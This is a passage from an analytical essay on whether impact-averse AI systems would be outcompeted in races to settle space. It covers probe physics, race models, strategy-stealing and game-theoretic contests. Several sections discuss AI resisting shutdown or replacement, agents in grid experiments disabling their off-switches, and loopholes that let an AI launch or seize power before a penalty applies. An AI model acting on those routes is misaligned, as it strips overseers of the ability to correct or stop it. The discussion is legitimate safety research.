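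Each probe has to carry its own braking fuel, which makes up most of its mass. Armstrong and Sandberg compare three kinds of rocket with a bare probe that relies on the expansion of the universe to slow down. The launch times below assume a complete Dyson swarm that turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power, and a launcher that loses half of that power.

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
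|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The masses are for the 30-gram replicator. The fastest probes need so many spares because, at 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade.

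Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to ours. The Milky Way is also much dustier than the space between galaxies, so the first probes might have to set up staging posts outside it. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) still accepts the basic result and discusses what the probes should do after they arrive.

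Sending one 15-ton fusion probe would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years. The owner of a thousandth of a Dyson swarm would collect that much in a small fraction of a second.

### Why the richer side wins an open race

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) analyses what happens when two groups from the same civilisation compete to settle the universe. Suppose a group has resources of mass R and can convert any of that mass into energy. It makes a fraction f into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them.

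The probes then have a total mass of fR, and the energy left over is (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. Accelerating the probes to speed v takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is a factor from relativity, 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²), that grows without limit as v approaches c. Setting the two energies equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that turns half its resources into probes can launch them at 87% of light speed. If it turns only a tenth into probes, they can reach 99.5%. These are upper limits, since no real launcher would be perfectly efficient.

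Under this formula, the richer group wins because it can launch the same probes at a higher speed. Suppose the poorer group has 1 unit of resources and makes 0.6 of it into probes, which travel at 80% of light speed. The richer group has 2 units, so it can build the same probes with 30% of its resources and launch them at 95.4% of light speed. At a star 100 light years away, the richer group arrives after 105 years and the poorer group after 125.

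The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets. This works if the richer group doesn't notice. If it does, it can do the same and still win those targets, though it may have to leave some others for later.

Extra wealth also stops making probes faster at some point, because dust and radiation limit their speed. Radiation starts to damage ordinary materials at a γ of a few, and a probe with a γ of 3 is already moving at 94% of light speed. Once both groups have reached the limit, Sandberg expects them to gamble on extra probes, including ones that will probably fail. The richer group can afford more of these, but the poorer one might get lucky.

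### Waiting for a faster ship

Leaving first is no use if a faster ship overtakes you. Sandberg puts this as a rule. If the destination is at distance L, a group that could leave now at speed v₁ should wait d years for a ship with speed v₂ if

L/v₁ > d + L/v₂

Suppose today's ship travels at 50% of light speed and a later one will travel at 60%. The trip to a star 100 light years away takes 200 years in the first ship and 167 in the second, so the faster ship is worth a wait of up to 33 years. For a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the faster ship is worth a wait of more than 800,000 years. For a trip of a billion light years, a speed improvement of one part in a billion justifies waiting a year.

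This seems to favour patience. Sandberg concludes that sensible competitors should wait until technology stops improving, but by then they will all have equally good ships, and the richer side will win. The weaker side can foresee this, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

The secret has to last long enough for the launch to succeed. Suppose the weaker side's probes travel at 80% of light speed and the richer side could reply with probes at 95.4%, as in the example above. The richer side can still arrive first if it replies in time:

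| Destination | Distance in light years | Weaker side's travel time | Time the richer side has to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.4 | 5.5 years | 11 months |
| A fairly near star | 100 | 125 years | 20 years |
| The far side of the Milky Way | 50,000 | 62,500 years | 10,000 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 3.1 million years | 500,000 years |

A head start of a year or two therefore has almost no effect on who gets other galaxies, but it can determine who gets the nearest star. That may be enough for a weak rival. If a rival with 4% of the Sun's output reaches Alpha Centauri first, it gains a star system that outshines the Sun. Once it has built a swarm there, its opponent's dominance at home matters much less.

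Secrecy can also help those who launch toward the edge of the reachable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg describe fugitives who travel so far and so close to the speed of light that nobody can catch them. By the time anyone works out which way they went, the expansion of the universe has put their destination out of reach.

### Gathering resources on the way

A poorer group can also win openly if the richer one is careless. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources uses them to travel to a destination 200 light years away. It travels at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A second group, with much less, could reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years going directly. It instead settles nearby stars first, pools their resources for a faster trip, and arrives after 214 years.

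The strategy works because the volume of space within reach grows with the cube of time. If settlers spread at speed v₃ for t years and each cubic light year contains resources ρ, they control

(4π/3) × ρ × (v₃t)³

Sandberg sets the density ρ at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year. On these figures, the settlers do best to leave after about 12 years. By then they have spread 6.6 light years and control nearly five solar systems' worth of material, enough to travel at about 98% of light speed. If they gather material for less than seven years, they are too slow, and if they gather it for more than 40, the other group's lead is too great.

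Sandberg calls the richer group's choice a major strategic mistake. The group could have sent faster probes to claim the same nearby stars, then gone on to the distant target with more energy than before.

The example also leaves out the time it takes to turn a new star system into a launch site, which Sandberg elsewhere puts at about 40 years. With that delay the second group would lose, because it would set out after year 40 and even light takes 200 years to cover the distance, so it could not arrive until after year 240. The delay matters less over longer distances. If the destination were 2,000 light years away, the group that left at once would take about 2,410 years, and the group that stopped to gather and build would take about 2,080.

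Stopping for resources also helps on the longest journeys, since the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% further if it stops every billion years to accelerate again.

### What expansion takes from those who wait

The loss from delay is very different if there is no rival. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a civilisation setting out now could still affect anything within 16.5 billion light years, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. Light leaving today could never reach anything farther away, because the space in between is expanding too quickly.

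The radius of the sphere of reachable galaxies shrinks by about one light year each year, as measured on a grid that expands with the universe. About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach, which is an enormous loss in absolute terms but only about one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years loses about 2%. Delay becomes serious only at around a billion years, when the loss reaches 20%. These percentages are much the same for probes travelling at 2% of light speed or faster.

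In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) had already rejected a rush into space for this reason. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the outcome by more than one part in 5 billion, whether by making the ships faster, the launch less likely to end in disaster, or the resulting civilisation better. A century of deliberation would be worthwhile if it raised the expected value of the outcome by more than one part in 50 million. A serious review of an irreversible decision would very likely do more good than that.

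Ord's figures assume that the galaxies will still be free when the ships arrive, but aliens could take them first. How soon aliens might arrive depends on how often civilisations begin sending probes between galaxies, how fast the probes travel and when the first ones set out. These are the key quantities in the astronomer David Kipping's model, which Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is close enough to matter. If that's right, only competitors here in the Solar System could make us lose much by waiting.

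### Can a latecomer take a settled star?

In Sandberg's model, races end on arrival because nobody can take what someone else has claimed. An owner could convert its matter into energy and waste it before an invader could take it, so the invader would use more resources than it gained. This would deter only an invader who wanted the resources. The owner's threat to destroy a star system must also be credible, and few owners would be less credible than an impact-averse AI.

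In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) argues in more detail that settled places are hard to conquer. "Defence-dominant" means that holding a place requires far fewer resources than taking it. Millidge imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, and considers three weapons.

Lasers are the most frightening weapons because they arrive without warning. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get here. The beam can hit a Dyson swarm, because the orbits of stars are predictable, but it will almost always miss a small habitat that changes course at random.

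Projectiles travelling at close to light speed can steer towards a moving target as they approach. However, one launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed arrives more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, so a watchful defender has time to prepare. The defender can blind the projectile and nudge it slightly off course instead of destroying it, because space is so empty that it will then probably never hit anything.

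Invasion ships have to slow down, and their engines would be visible for thousands of years while they did. The invaders would then have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy full of enemies.

Millidge concludes that most galaxies will stay with whoever settles them first, with short early wars only where two groups arrive at about the same time. Latecomers would have little hope of fighting their way in. In *War in space*, a podcast episode about the analysis, Wiblin suggests that this might matter for decisions humanity faces fairly soon.

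But the analysis is least reassuring about the period that matters most here, the first contest after a launch from the Solar System. Millidge, who is not a physicist, assumes that both sides are mature, well prepared and millions of light years apart, whereas this contest would be between young settlements around neighbouring stars. Millidge expects attack and defence to be much more evenly matched at that scale, with only a small advantage for the defender. Lasers would be far more dangerous with a light delay of years instead of millions of years, and there would be less warning of projectiles. A civilisation that still depended on planets and its first Dyson swarm would be extremely vulnerable to a surprise attack.

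Carlsmith is wary of strong claims on either side. In his 2025 talk, he said that people often tell him they are confident space warfare is defence-dominant, and that their confidence surprises him, though he does not claim to be an expert on the physics. If those people are wrong, agents with good values might have to keep up an arms race against "locusts", his name for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Bargaining would not end the race, because locusts would be happy to build weapons forever.

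A commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the forum version of the talk, thought Carlsmith was too pessimistic and put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80%. The commenter argued that space is so large that sending an attacking force takes a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a supply of them first can protect it with a small fraction of what they hold. When another reader pressed for reasons, the commenter also gave a good argument against this view. The most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they cannot dodge, and a defender who does without them gives up a lot of efficiency for safety.

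The same commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that an agent could trigger something like vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. The 80% estimate leaves this out because nobody would gain resources from it, but if it is possible, a small, desperate rival could ruin a well-defended neighbour. The 80% therefore covers only whether settlers can keep what they claim from others who want it, and it is a guess based on a short argument.

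### When arriving first is final

If defence is dominant even between neighbouring stars, a rival that reached Alpha Centauri a month before everyone else could keep it for good, so the 11 months in the table above would be a real deadline. However, a restrained party could also hold on to the Solar System. It would lose the rest of the galaxy but would probably be safe at home.

If attack is easier than defense, the side with more resources can later take a star that its rival reached first. This helps a restrained party while it has more resources than its rival. But once the rival has settled enough stars to have more, it becomes a serious threat because it can return and take the Sun.

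The most likely situation may be that stars change hands fairly easily at first, but whole galaxies later become almost impossible to conquer. Rivals could then still respond effectively for a limited time after a launch, probably decades or centuries, because a young settlement needs time to build defences. Nobody has modelled this in any detail.

Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk argued that a launch may be impossible to undo, whether attack or defence is easy. If attack is easy, distant branches of a civilisation may eventually destroy one another, and if defence is easy, nobody can stop a branch that turns cruel.

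### What a restrained AI gives up

An impact-averse AI will not launch, so it gives up the advantage of being early. Being early matters most for the nearest stars, where a few months can decide who wins. For distant galaxies, the AI could wait thousands of years without losing anything, provided it was richer than its rivals and willing to launch in the end.

That last condition is the difficult one. Sandberg's richer group wins by sending faster probes to the same places. A restrained AI that refuses to send any gets no benefit from its wealth in this kind of race, even if it controls most of the Solar System's industry when a rival's first probe leaves. It also cannot use the strategy from the 200-light-year example, since gathering resources from nearby stars means settling them.

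A restrained AI would not launch by *surprise*, but it could make it hard for others to do so. Telescopes and inspections change very little and are easy to reverse, so even a strict impact penalty should permit them. With good enough monitoring, the weaker side could no longer count on a head start. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest the more drastic method of filling most of the universe with "police probes" that interfere only with unauthorised settlers, but that would itself require a launch on an enormous scale.

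People can be at the same disadvantage without any impact penalty. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short forum essay, points out that friendly AIs may work for police forces, armies or governments that have no mandate to settle space, or whose leaders do not want to. Another comment on Carlsmith's talk warned that a race to launch probes could disadvantage anyone who wanted more time to reflect.

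If everybody waited a century to launch, the loss would be about 300 galaxies out of 20 billion. But if one rival launched while everybody else waited, those who waited could lose every star but the Sun.

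## Could a restrained AI compete now and be restrained later?

If a restrained AI would lose space to its rivals by holding back, it might delay its restraint. It could build factories and claim asteroids as fast as they do, and restrain itself only once its position was secure. There is a general argument that agents with good values can copy their rivals in this way, and it has also been applied to interstellar settlement. Both versions are harder to apply to an AI with an impact penalty.

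### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that an AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things that people like. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued for this by dividing the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as much skill at gaining influence. With 100 equal competitors, each should expect 1% of the influence, so the people together should expect 99%.

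This works only if people can copy whatever the AI does. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous one that would gain them about as much "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. For example, if the AI makes money by trading, an AI working for people can make the same trades and put the money in their account. But some strategies are open only to large groups. An agent that works mainly with others who share its values needs enough of them, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but a minority may be too small to copy it from a majority.

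Taylor's argument also requires the contest to be unit-sum, meaning the shares always add up to 1, so one side's gain is another's loss. Otherwise the 100 groups could copy one another perfectly and end up with equal shares of very little. Christiano thinks the total is nearly fixed, because it depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can affect yet. Settling space sooner would increase it only slightly, since our decisions change the date by decades and astronomical events take far longer.

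Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to align AI. If every advanced AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. Restraint has the same problem if developers can build powerful AIs but can't give them an impact penalty that works.

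Restrained agents have other disadvantages. A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half. The majority can't copy this threat, presumably because it has far more to lose. Christiano has no strong view on how serious such threats are but could imagine them being "a big deal". Reckless agents can also use productive but dangerous technologies that careful agents avoid. Christiano worries less about this because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident.

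The last item on the list is that people value things besides long-run influence. If the AI devoted everything it had to gaining influence and people devoted only a tenth of what they had, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, after which people could compete as well as before. Scruples about *how* to gather resources are more serious, because a rival without them could keep pulling ahead. Christiano expects, without much confidence, that most human preferences are compatible with gathering resources.

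An impact penalty discourages an AI from gathering resources, at least if the penalty counts gains in ability as impact. It applies each time the AI expands, so the AI's disadvantage compounds, as in the earlier growth examples.

Wei Dai saw a conflict between deferring to people and competing well, because an AI that respects its users' short-term wishes will also respect their mistakes, such as failing to understand a rival's subtler strategies. Christiano replied that these wishes are broad, such as acquiring influence and staying in control of it, so the AI can work out the details. This is a reasonable answer for an AI whose users want more influence, but it doesn't help an AI instructed to leave the world alone.

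### Settling first and living well later

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, made a similar argument about space in a 2012 blog post. In his example, two neighbouring civilisations start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost as fast as the Locusts, because they could wait until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could get to before using their resources for happy lives.

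The extra aim adds very little to a probe. Each probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and designs for everything it will build, which might take up many billions of gigabytes. Instructions about what to do at the end might add a billionth to that, and could even be a simple order to obey later messages from home. Since data storage is only a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman guessed that the instructions might reduce its speed by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than random differences in the spacing of stars.

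The expansion of the universe limits the race to some billions of light years, which is too short for this small handicap to matter. Without that limit, the handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts could surround them.

The instructions also have to stay intact through repeated copying. Shulman pointed out that computers can compare duplicates and correct errors, so accidental mutations should be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. This weakens the analogy with natural selection, which needs variation. But error correction doesn't prevent an AI from deliberately rewriting itself.

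A commenter doubted that anyone would bother to add a benevolent goal when plain replicators would be easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches would need a huge mobilisation of resources, and that few people would rally around a plan to create Locusts. That is a fair point in favour of the Eudaimonians, but it doesn't help an impact-averse AI, which has no expedition for people to rally around.

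The economist Robin Hanson agreed with Shulman in a comment, but added a condition. He said settlers who control much of the early frontier can end up with much of what remains unburned if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a star system for their own purposes only when it is too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience.

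### Why the fastest settlers hold the frontier

Hanson modelled this race much earlier, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, settlers' values vary or can change, and each colony makes its own decisions. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them. The settlers have been spreading long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

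A colony grows for s years and then launches N "seeds", which each fly a distance x at speed v. If only one seed in A survives the trip, the number of new colonies per old colony is

G = N ÷ A

If we ignore the time a seed needs to stop, one generation takes T = s + x/v years, and the settlers advance at an average speed of x/T.

Suppose that G is above 1 for the colonies at the front, so that their numbers are growing. Some of them could launch slightly earlier, with fewer seeds, or aim slightly farther, so that fewer seeds survived. As long as G didn't drop below 1, their descendants would continue to spread and would now be ahead of everyone else. The front therefore ends up belonging to the settlers who

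maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1

If this limit binds, G is exactly 1 for them. They have turned all their spare growth into speed, and on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony.

In an example with invented numbers, each flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, and one seed in 16 survives. A colony can launch one seed after 10 years of growth, and the number it can launch then doubles every 5 years.

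| Years before launch | Seeds launched | New colonies | Average speed (share of light speed) | Years to cover 1,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64 | 4 | 16.7% | 6,000 |
| 30 | 16 | 1 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 25 | 8 | 0.5 | 22.2% | Dies out on average |

The settlers who wait 40 years quadruple their numbers every generation, but by the time they have covered 1,000 light years, their rivals have been there for 1,000 years. Settlers who kept a tenth of their output for their own enjoyment and launched 16 seeds with the rest would need about nine months longer in each generation, which would put them 76 years behind after 1,000 light years. Shulman's settlers avoid this delay by keeping nothing for themselves until the race is over.

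Colonists in the race benefit from putting a lot of resources into anything that helps their seeds survive. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. After a launch, any colonists left behind also want to leave as soon as possible, so nobody has much reason to save resources for later.

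Hanson's results suggest that settlers with these values would not leave the Solar System until economic growth had begun to slow. While industry is growing quickly, they gain more by staying and launching better-equipped seeds later. An AI that postponed its restraint would therefore have to postpone it throughout the industrial competition within the Solar System, not just during a quick trip to the nearest star.

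The model may exaggerate how strongly interstellar expansion favors the fastest settlers. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes reach nearly every available star within two or three generations, so the fastest settlers have little time to get ahead. But an AI that refuses to send any probes would still lose the stars to its rivals in a single generation.

Some astronomers had expected selection to favour restraint instead. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who predicted that only civilisations with non-material goals would survive the limits to growth around their own stars. William Newman and Carl Sagan argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so those that last long enough to settle the galaxy will be peaceful. Restrained AIs would likewise benefit if reckless ones tended to destroy themselves before they could launch. But Newman and Sagan admitted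 that a civilisation's peacefulness has to extend, with very high precision, to every state and individual. Even if nine in ten expansionist civilisations destroyed themselves, the tenth could still fill the galaxy.

### Why an impact-averse AI can't use Shulman's strategy

The Eudaimonians can postpone what they want because they have no objection to expanding. They give up some happy lives now and get many more later. An impact-averse AI would have to give up its restraint to compete now, and later restraint wouldn't cancel the penalty for what it had already done. Even if its probes had little impact after arriving, nobody could recall them or easily restore the asteroids and planets they had used to make copies.

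Someone who wanted as many stars as possible to remain untouched could follow Shulman's strategy very closely by racing to claim the stars, using a few for material, and then leaving the rest as they were. An instruction to stop would put them at no greater disadvantage than an instruction to build happy homes. The problem is the impact penalty, which counts the changes that the AI itself makes and gives it no credit for preventing larger changes by others, so the AI can't justify using one star to stop others from using a thousand.

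An impact-averse AI would also lose to the Eudaimonians, who want good things but count here as unrestrained rivals because they have no penalty on impact. Shulman's argument is therefore reassuring about most human values but not about restraint. It makes the fourth premise of the displacement argument look false for agents in general, but leaves it largely intact for impact-averse ones.

How much restraint would hold an AI back before the launch depends on which impact penalty it has. An AI under relative reachability could copy much of a rival's growth on Earth without postponing its restraint, while one under attainable utility preservation could fall behind as soon as its rival began to expand.

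### Start dates

Designers might try to avoid the problem by delaying the penalty. Suppose the AI in the planet-mapping example has no penalty until 2100 and the usual one afterwards. Before 2100, launching probes scores 0.99 and building the telescope scores 0.90, so the AI launches the probes. A later start date lets the AI compete for longer, but it also gives the AI a reason to make every drastic change before the penalty begins.

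The designers could separately forbid launches during the free period, but they would then be back to writing lists of safety rules. When the penalty started, its baseline might also be a world that already contained the AI's factories and monopolies, and perhaps its probes, in which case the AI would be penalised for dismantling them.

It would also be hard to know whether the restraint would ever arrive. Until 2100, an AI that was going to become restrained might behave just like one that never would. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger (2019) points out a related problem with impact penalties in general. Developers usually add the penalty to the training score, which does little good if the trained AI ends up with some other goal. If the penalty applies immediately, developers at least have a chance to notice this failure while the AI is still weak.

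The penalty could instead compare the world with the baseline only at a final date. The AI could then build anything it could undo by that date. This would still rule out interstellar probes, since the AI could not recall them. But if the AI still had rivals at the final date, it would have to dismantle its industry while they kept theirs, so its displacement would only be delayed. Until then, people would have to live with an extremely powerful AI and trust it to meet the deadline.

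People could also make the switch themselves, by competing using an unrestrained AI and then replacing it with a restrained one before anyone launches into space. The first AI would have to accept being replaced, and Turner's results suggest that most goals give an AI a reason to keep running. An AI like the one Nayebi proposes, which ranks deference and a working off-switch above its task, should be more willing to be replaced.

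The harder part might be finding owners willing to switch. They would need the foresight and self-control that Hanson mentioned, and they couldn't program these traits into themselves. They would have to give up their most productive system just after it had made them rich, possibly while a rival kept its own.

### Exemptions

A penalty could instead apply to launches but not to gathering money, energy and machinery. The AI could then keep up with its rivals' industrial growth, and the argument from slower growth would be much weaker. But the AI would also be free to gather power, and in the 2019 grid experiments, agents whose penalties ignored such gains still disabled their off-switches.

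The exemption would also need a clear boundary between mining expeditions and interstellar launches. An AI permitted to mine asteroids could move on to comets, and the most distant comets may be more than a light year from the Sun.

A narrower exemption would let the AI copy its rivals but never act first. This would work well as long as every rival held back. But if one launched, the restrained AI would launch too, and the galaxy would fill with two kinds of probes instead of one. The restrained AI could also launch in response to a false report that a rival had done so.

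Some penalties might contain an exemption like this by accident. Suppose the AI predicts that a rival will fill the galaxy with probes anyway. If the penalty is based on comparing states of the world, it might be small for getting there first, because the galaxy ends up full of probes either way. Launching might then score higher than using the telescope in the mapping example, and the AI would launch because it expected its rival to.

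Overseers may find it hard to judge some of the strategies that an AI needs to stay competitive. Hubinger proposes letting the AI skip the usual evaluation if it can demonstrate that a strategy is value-neutral, meaning that it doesn't favour some goals over others. If everyone had access to such a strategy, the division of resources between their goals would stay the same.

Hubinger measures neutrality with a variant of attainable utility preservation. It uses the standard deviation of the changes in the AI's scores on its side goals, which measures how much the changes differ from one another, instead of their average size.

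Suppose an AI could score 10 on each of three goals. One plan would raise all three scores to 15, and another would raise the first to 25 and leave the others at 10. The average change is 5 for both plans, so attainable utility preservation penalises them equally. The standard deviation of the changes is 0 for the first plan and about 7 for the second, so only the first is neutral.

General industrial growth looks more like the first plan, since energy and machinery are useful for almost everything. The exemption could therefore remove much of the handicap that attainable utility preservation puts on a growing AI. But it could also allow the AI to resist shutdown because, as one commenter pointed out, avoiding deactivation is good for almost all goals and so has a small standard deviation.

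Hubinger goes on to suggest that an action has an objective impact to the extent that it changes which values control which resources, that is, to the extent that it breaks the strategy-stealing assumption. An AI with this kind of impact penalty could grow as fast as its rivals, since it would only be keeping its share of resources. But if every party launched probes in proportion to its wealth, the shares would stay the same, so the penalty wouldn't prevent the launches. The same problem applies to any exemption that lets a restrained AI match a rival's launch.

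### Locusts and scruples

Carlsmith uses the name "locusts" much as Shulman does, but is less sure that agents with other values could keep up with them. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The Eudaimonians and a paperclip-maker would both be reluctant to do the same, because they want to use that galaxy for something else.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from a race that everybody would like to slow down, where the competitors have a reason to coordinate because they all want to avoid the waste. A paperclip-maker would welcome an agreement to stop burning galaxies because it could then make more paperclips, but a locust would gain nothing from it.

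In the discussion after his talk, Carlsmith admitted that the example was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the most awkward rival from all possible value systems. Real competitors might not include anything like a locust. But he thinks competition may gradually push agents in that direction. Each time an agent starts to value power and growth for their own sake, and not only for what they help it achieve, it may gain a small advantage.

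His other examples don't need such an unusual rival. An agent with moral constraints may refuse to lie or steal, and it may reject an effective strategy that involves a lot of suffering. It may have frail humans to protect. It may also spend resources on keeping its values from drifting, while a rival doesn't try to control what its successors value. Less cautious agents could pull ahead because they never stopped to think about this, even if that was a mistake by their own standards.

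These disadvantages are not certain, because a rival may also have scruples. A rival state might, for example, refuse to steal technology or insist on keeping humans involved in its decisions. Carlsmith notes that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges actions by their results. A utilitarian and a paperclip-maker can behave identically until they have won, because each cares only about the outcome. Such identical behavior is much less plausible for an agent that also cares about what it does along the way.

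### A game that the cautious player gives up

In April 2026, Wei Dai published a small game to show that strategy-stealing can fail even for agents that care only about outcomes. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. A assigns a value of 3 to its own victory, 2 to B's victory and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. B assigns 3 to its own victory and 0 to everything else.

A moves first and has a dangerous button. If A presses it, A has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both players lose. A can also surrender, which makes B the winner, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both players pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

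The way to solve the game is to start with B. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press if it gets the chance. A can foresee this, and its options are therefore worth the following:

| A's choice | What happens | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time, and both lose 40% of the time | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time, and both lose 40% of the time | 1.2 | 1.8 |
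| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 3 |

A does best to surrender, because it would mind a disaster more than B's victory. It can't copy B's threat to press the button, because B minds a disaster no more than A's victory. No one presses the button and nothing is wasted, but A, the more cautious player, loses everything.

The result depends on how bad A thinks B's victory would be. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8 instead of 2, A would press the button and accept a 40% chance of disaster. Backers who regarded an interstellar launch as almost as bad as a disaster would not give up power quietly to prevent a dangerous race, and might join it.

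An impact-averse AI would probably pass if its baseline were the world in which it did nothing, because passing is the closest thing in the game to inaction. B would then press, and the AI would not be penalised for the consequences. Passing gives A the worst result of its three choices and still leaves a 40% chance of disaster. An AI can therefore follow its impact penalty correctly and still produce an outcome that the people who wanted restraint would have very much wanted to avoid.

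Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Wei Dai had named as taking the strategy-stealing assumption seriously, defended a limited form of it. Greenblatt argued that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cared chiefly about long-run resources, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Greenblatt agreed that strategy-stealing can fail for agents that aren't trying to maximise their long-run resources, and an impact-averse AI is one of them.

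Greenblatt also accepted that copying a rival may be very unpleasant. For instance, people might have to stay in bunkers to avoid engineered diseases and limit what they heard from outside so that nobody could manipulate them. Another participant thought Wei Dai's criticism was too narrow, since only about two of Christiano's eleven failures came from breaking the unit-sum condition.

### How much would a race burn?

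Greenblatt and Wei Dai also disagreed about whether settling the universe would be unit-sum. Wei Dai thought Hanson's model described a tragedy of the commons, in which competitors waste shared resources because each wants a larger share. Greenblatt considered this possible but fairly unlikely, because a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, and burning more would gain very little. Greenblatt also expected the parties to negotiate easily, since few of them would have locust-like values.

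Greenblatt admitted he had not looked into the question seriously. Wei Dai replied with an argument, written by a language model, that each increase in speed requires vastly more resources as a probe approaches the speed of light. Another participant objected that, beyond a certain point, going faster gives no meaningful advantage, as with an increase from 99.99% to 99.999% of light speed. This fits Sandberg's finding that high speeds need only a small share of a rich civilisation's resources. Wei Dai conceded the point about speed but argued that competitors could still gain by sending more colony ships and warships.

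Wei Dai then gave a simple model of such a contest. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up some of what they have. If player A spends c_A and player B spends c_B, A ends up with

U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A ÷ (c_A + c_B)

The first part is what A has left in the first galaxy, and the second is its share of the new one. Each player keeps spending until the last unit spent gains just one unit in the second galaxy. This happens when both spend 0.25, half of what they started with. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, compared with 1 each if they had divided it without a contest.

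The model assumes that spending twice as much always has the same effect on the odds, however much the players have already spent. If a handful of probes is enough to claim a galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, the model is too pessimistic. Raising c_A and c_B in the second part of the formula to a power r could correct for this. When r is 1, this is Wei Dai's model. As r gets smaller, extra spending makes less difference, and two equal players each spend r/4. With r at 0.1, they spend only 5% of what they have.

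This version can also show what happens if B is a locust that cares only about the second galaxy, or if A has a penalty that makes each unit it spends count three times:

| Contest | A spends | B spends | A's share of the second galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players, r = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal players, r = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| B is a locust, r = 1 | 41% | 100% | 29% |
| A has a penalty, r = 1 | 13% | 38% | 25% |
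| A has a penalty, r = 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 47% |
| A refuses to spend anything | 0% | Almost nothing | 0% |

If Greenblatt is right that a race would need few resources, a mild penalty on using resources hardly matters. A player with such a penalty still gets 47% of the second galaxy when r is 0.1. But an impact penalty on launching probes is unlikely to be mild or to grow in proportion to the resources the AI uses. A single self-replicating probe can eventually fill a galaxy, so the first launch causes most of the impact. The fewer resources the race needs, the fewer an unrestrained rival has to use to take everything the restrained AI refuses to compete for.

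## Can an impact-averse AI stop a rival's launch without breaking its own rule?

Suppose a restrained AI controls most of the Solar System's industry, and a rival with a small share is a month away from launching self-replicating probes. The restrained AI could easily disable the rival's launcher. Whether its impact penalty allows this depends largely on the baseline, the state of the world against which the penalty measures the AI's effects.

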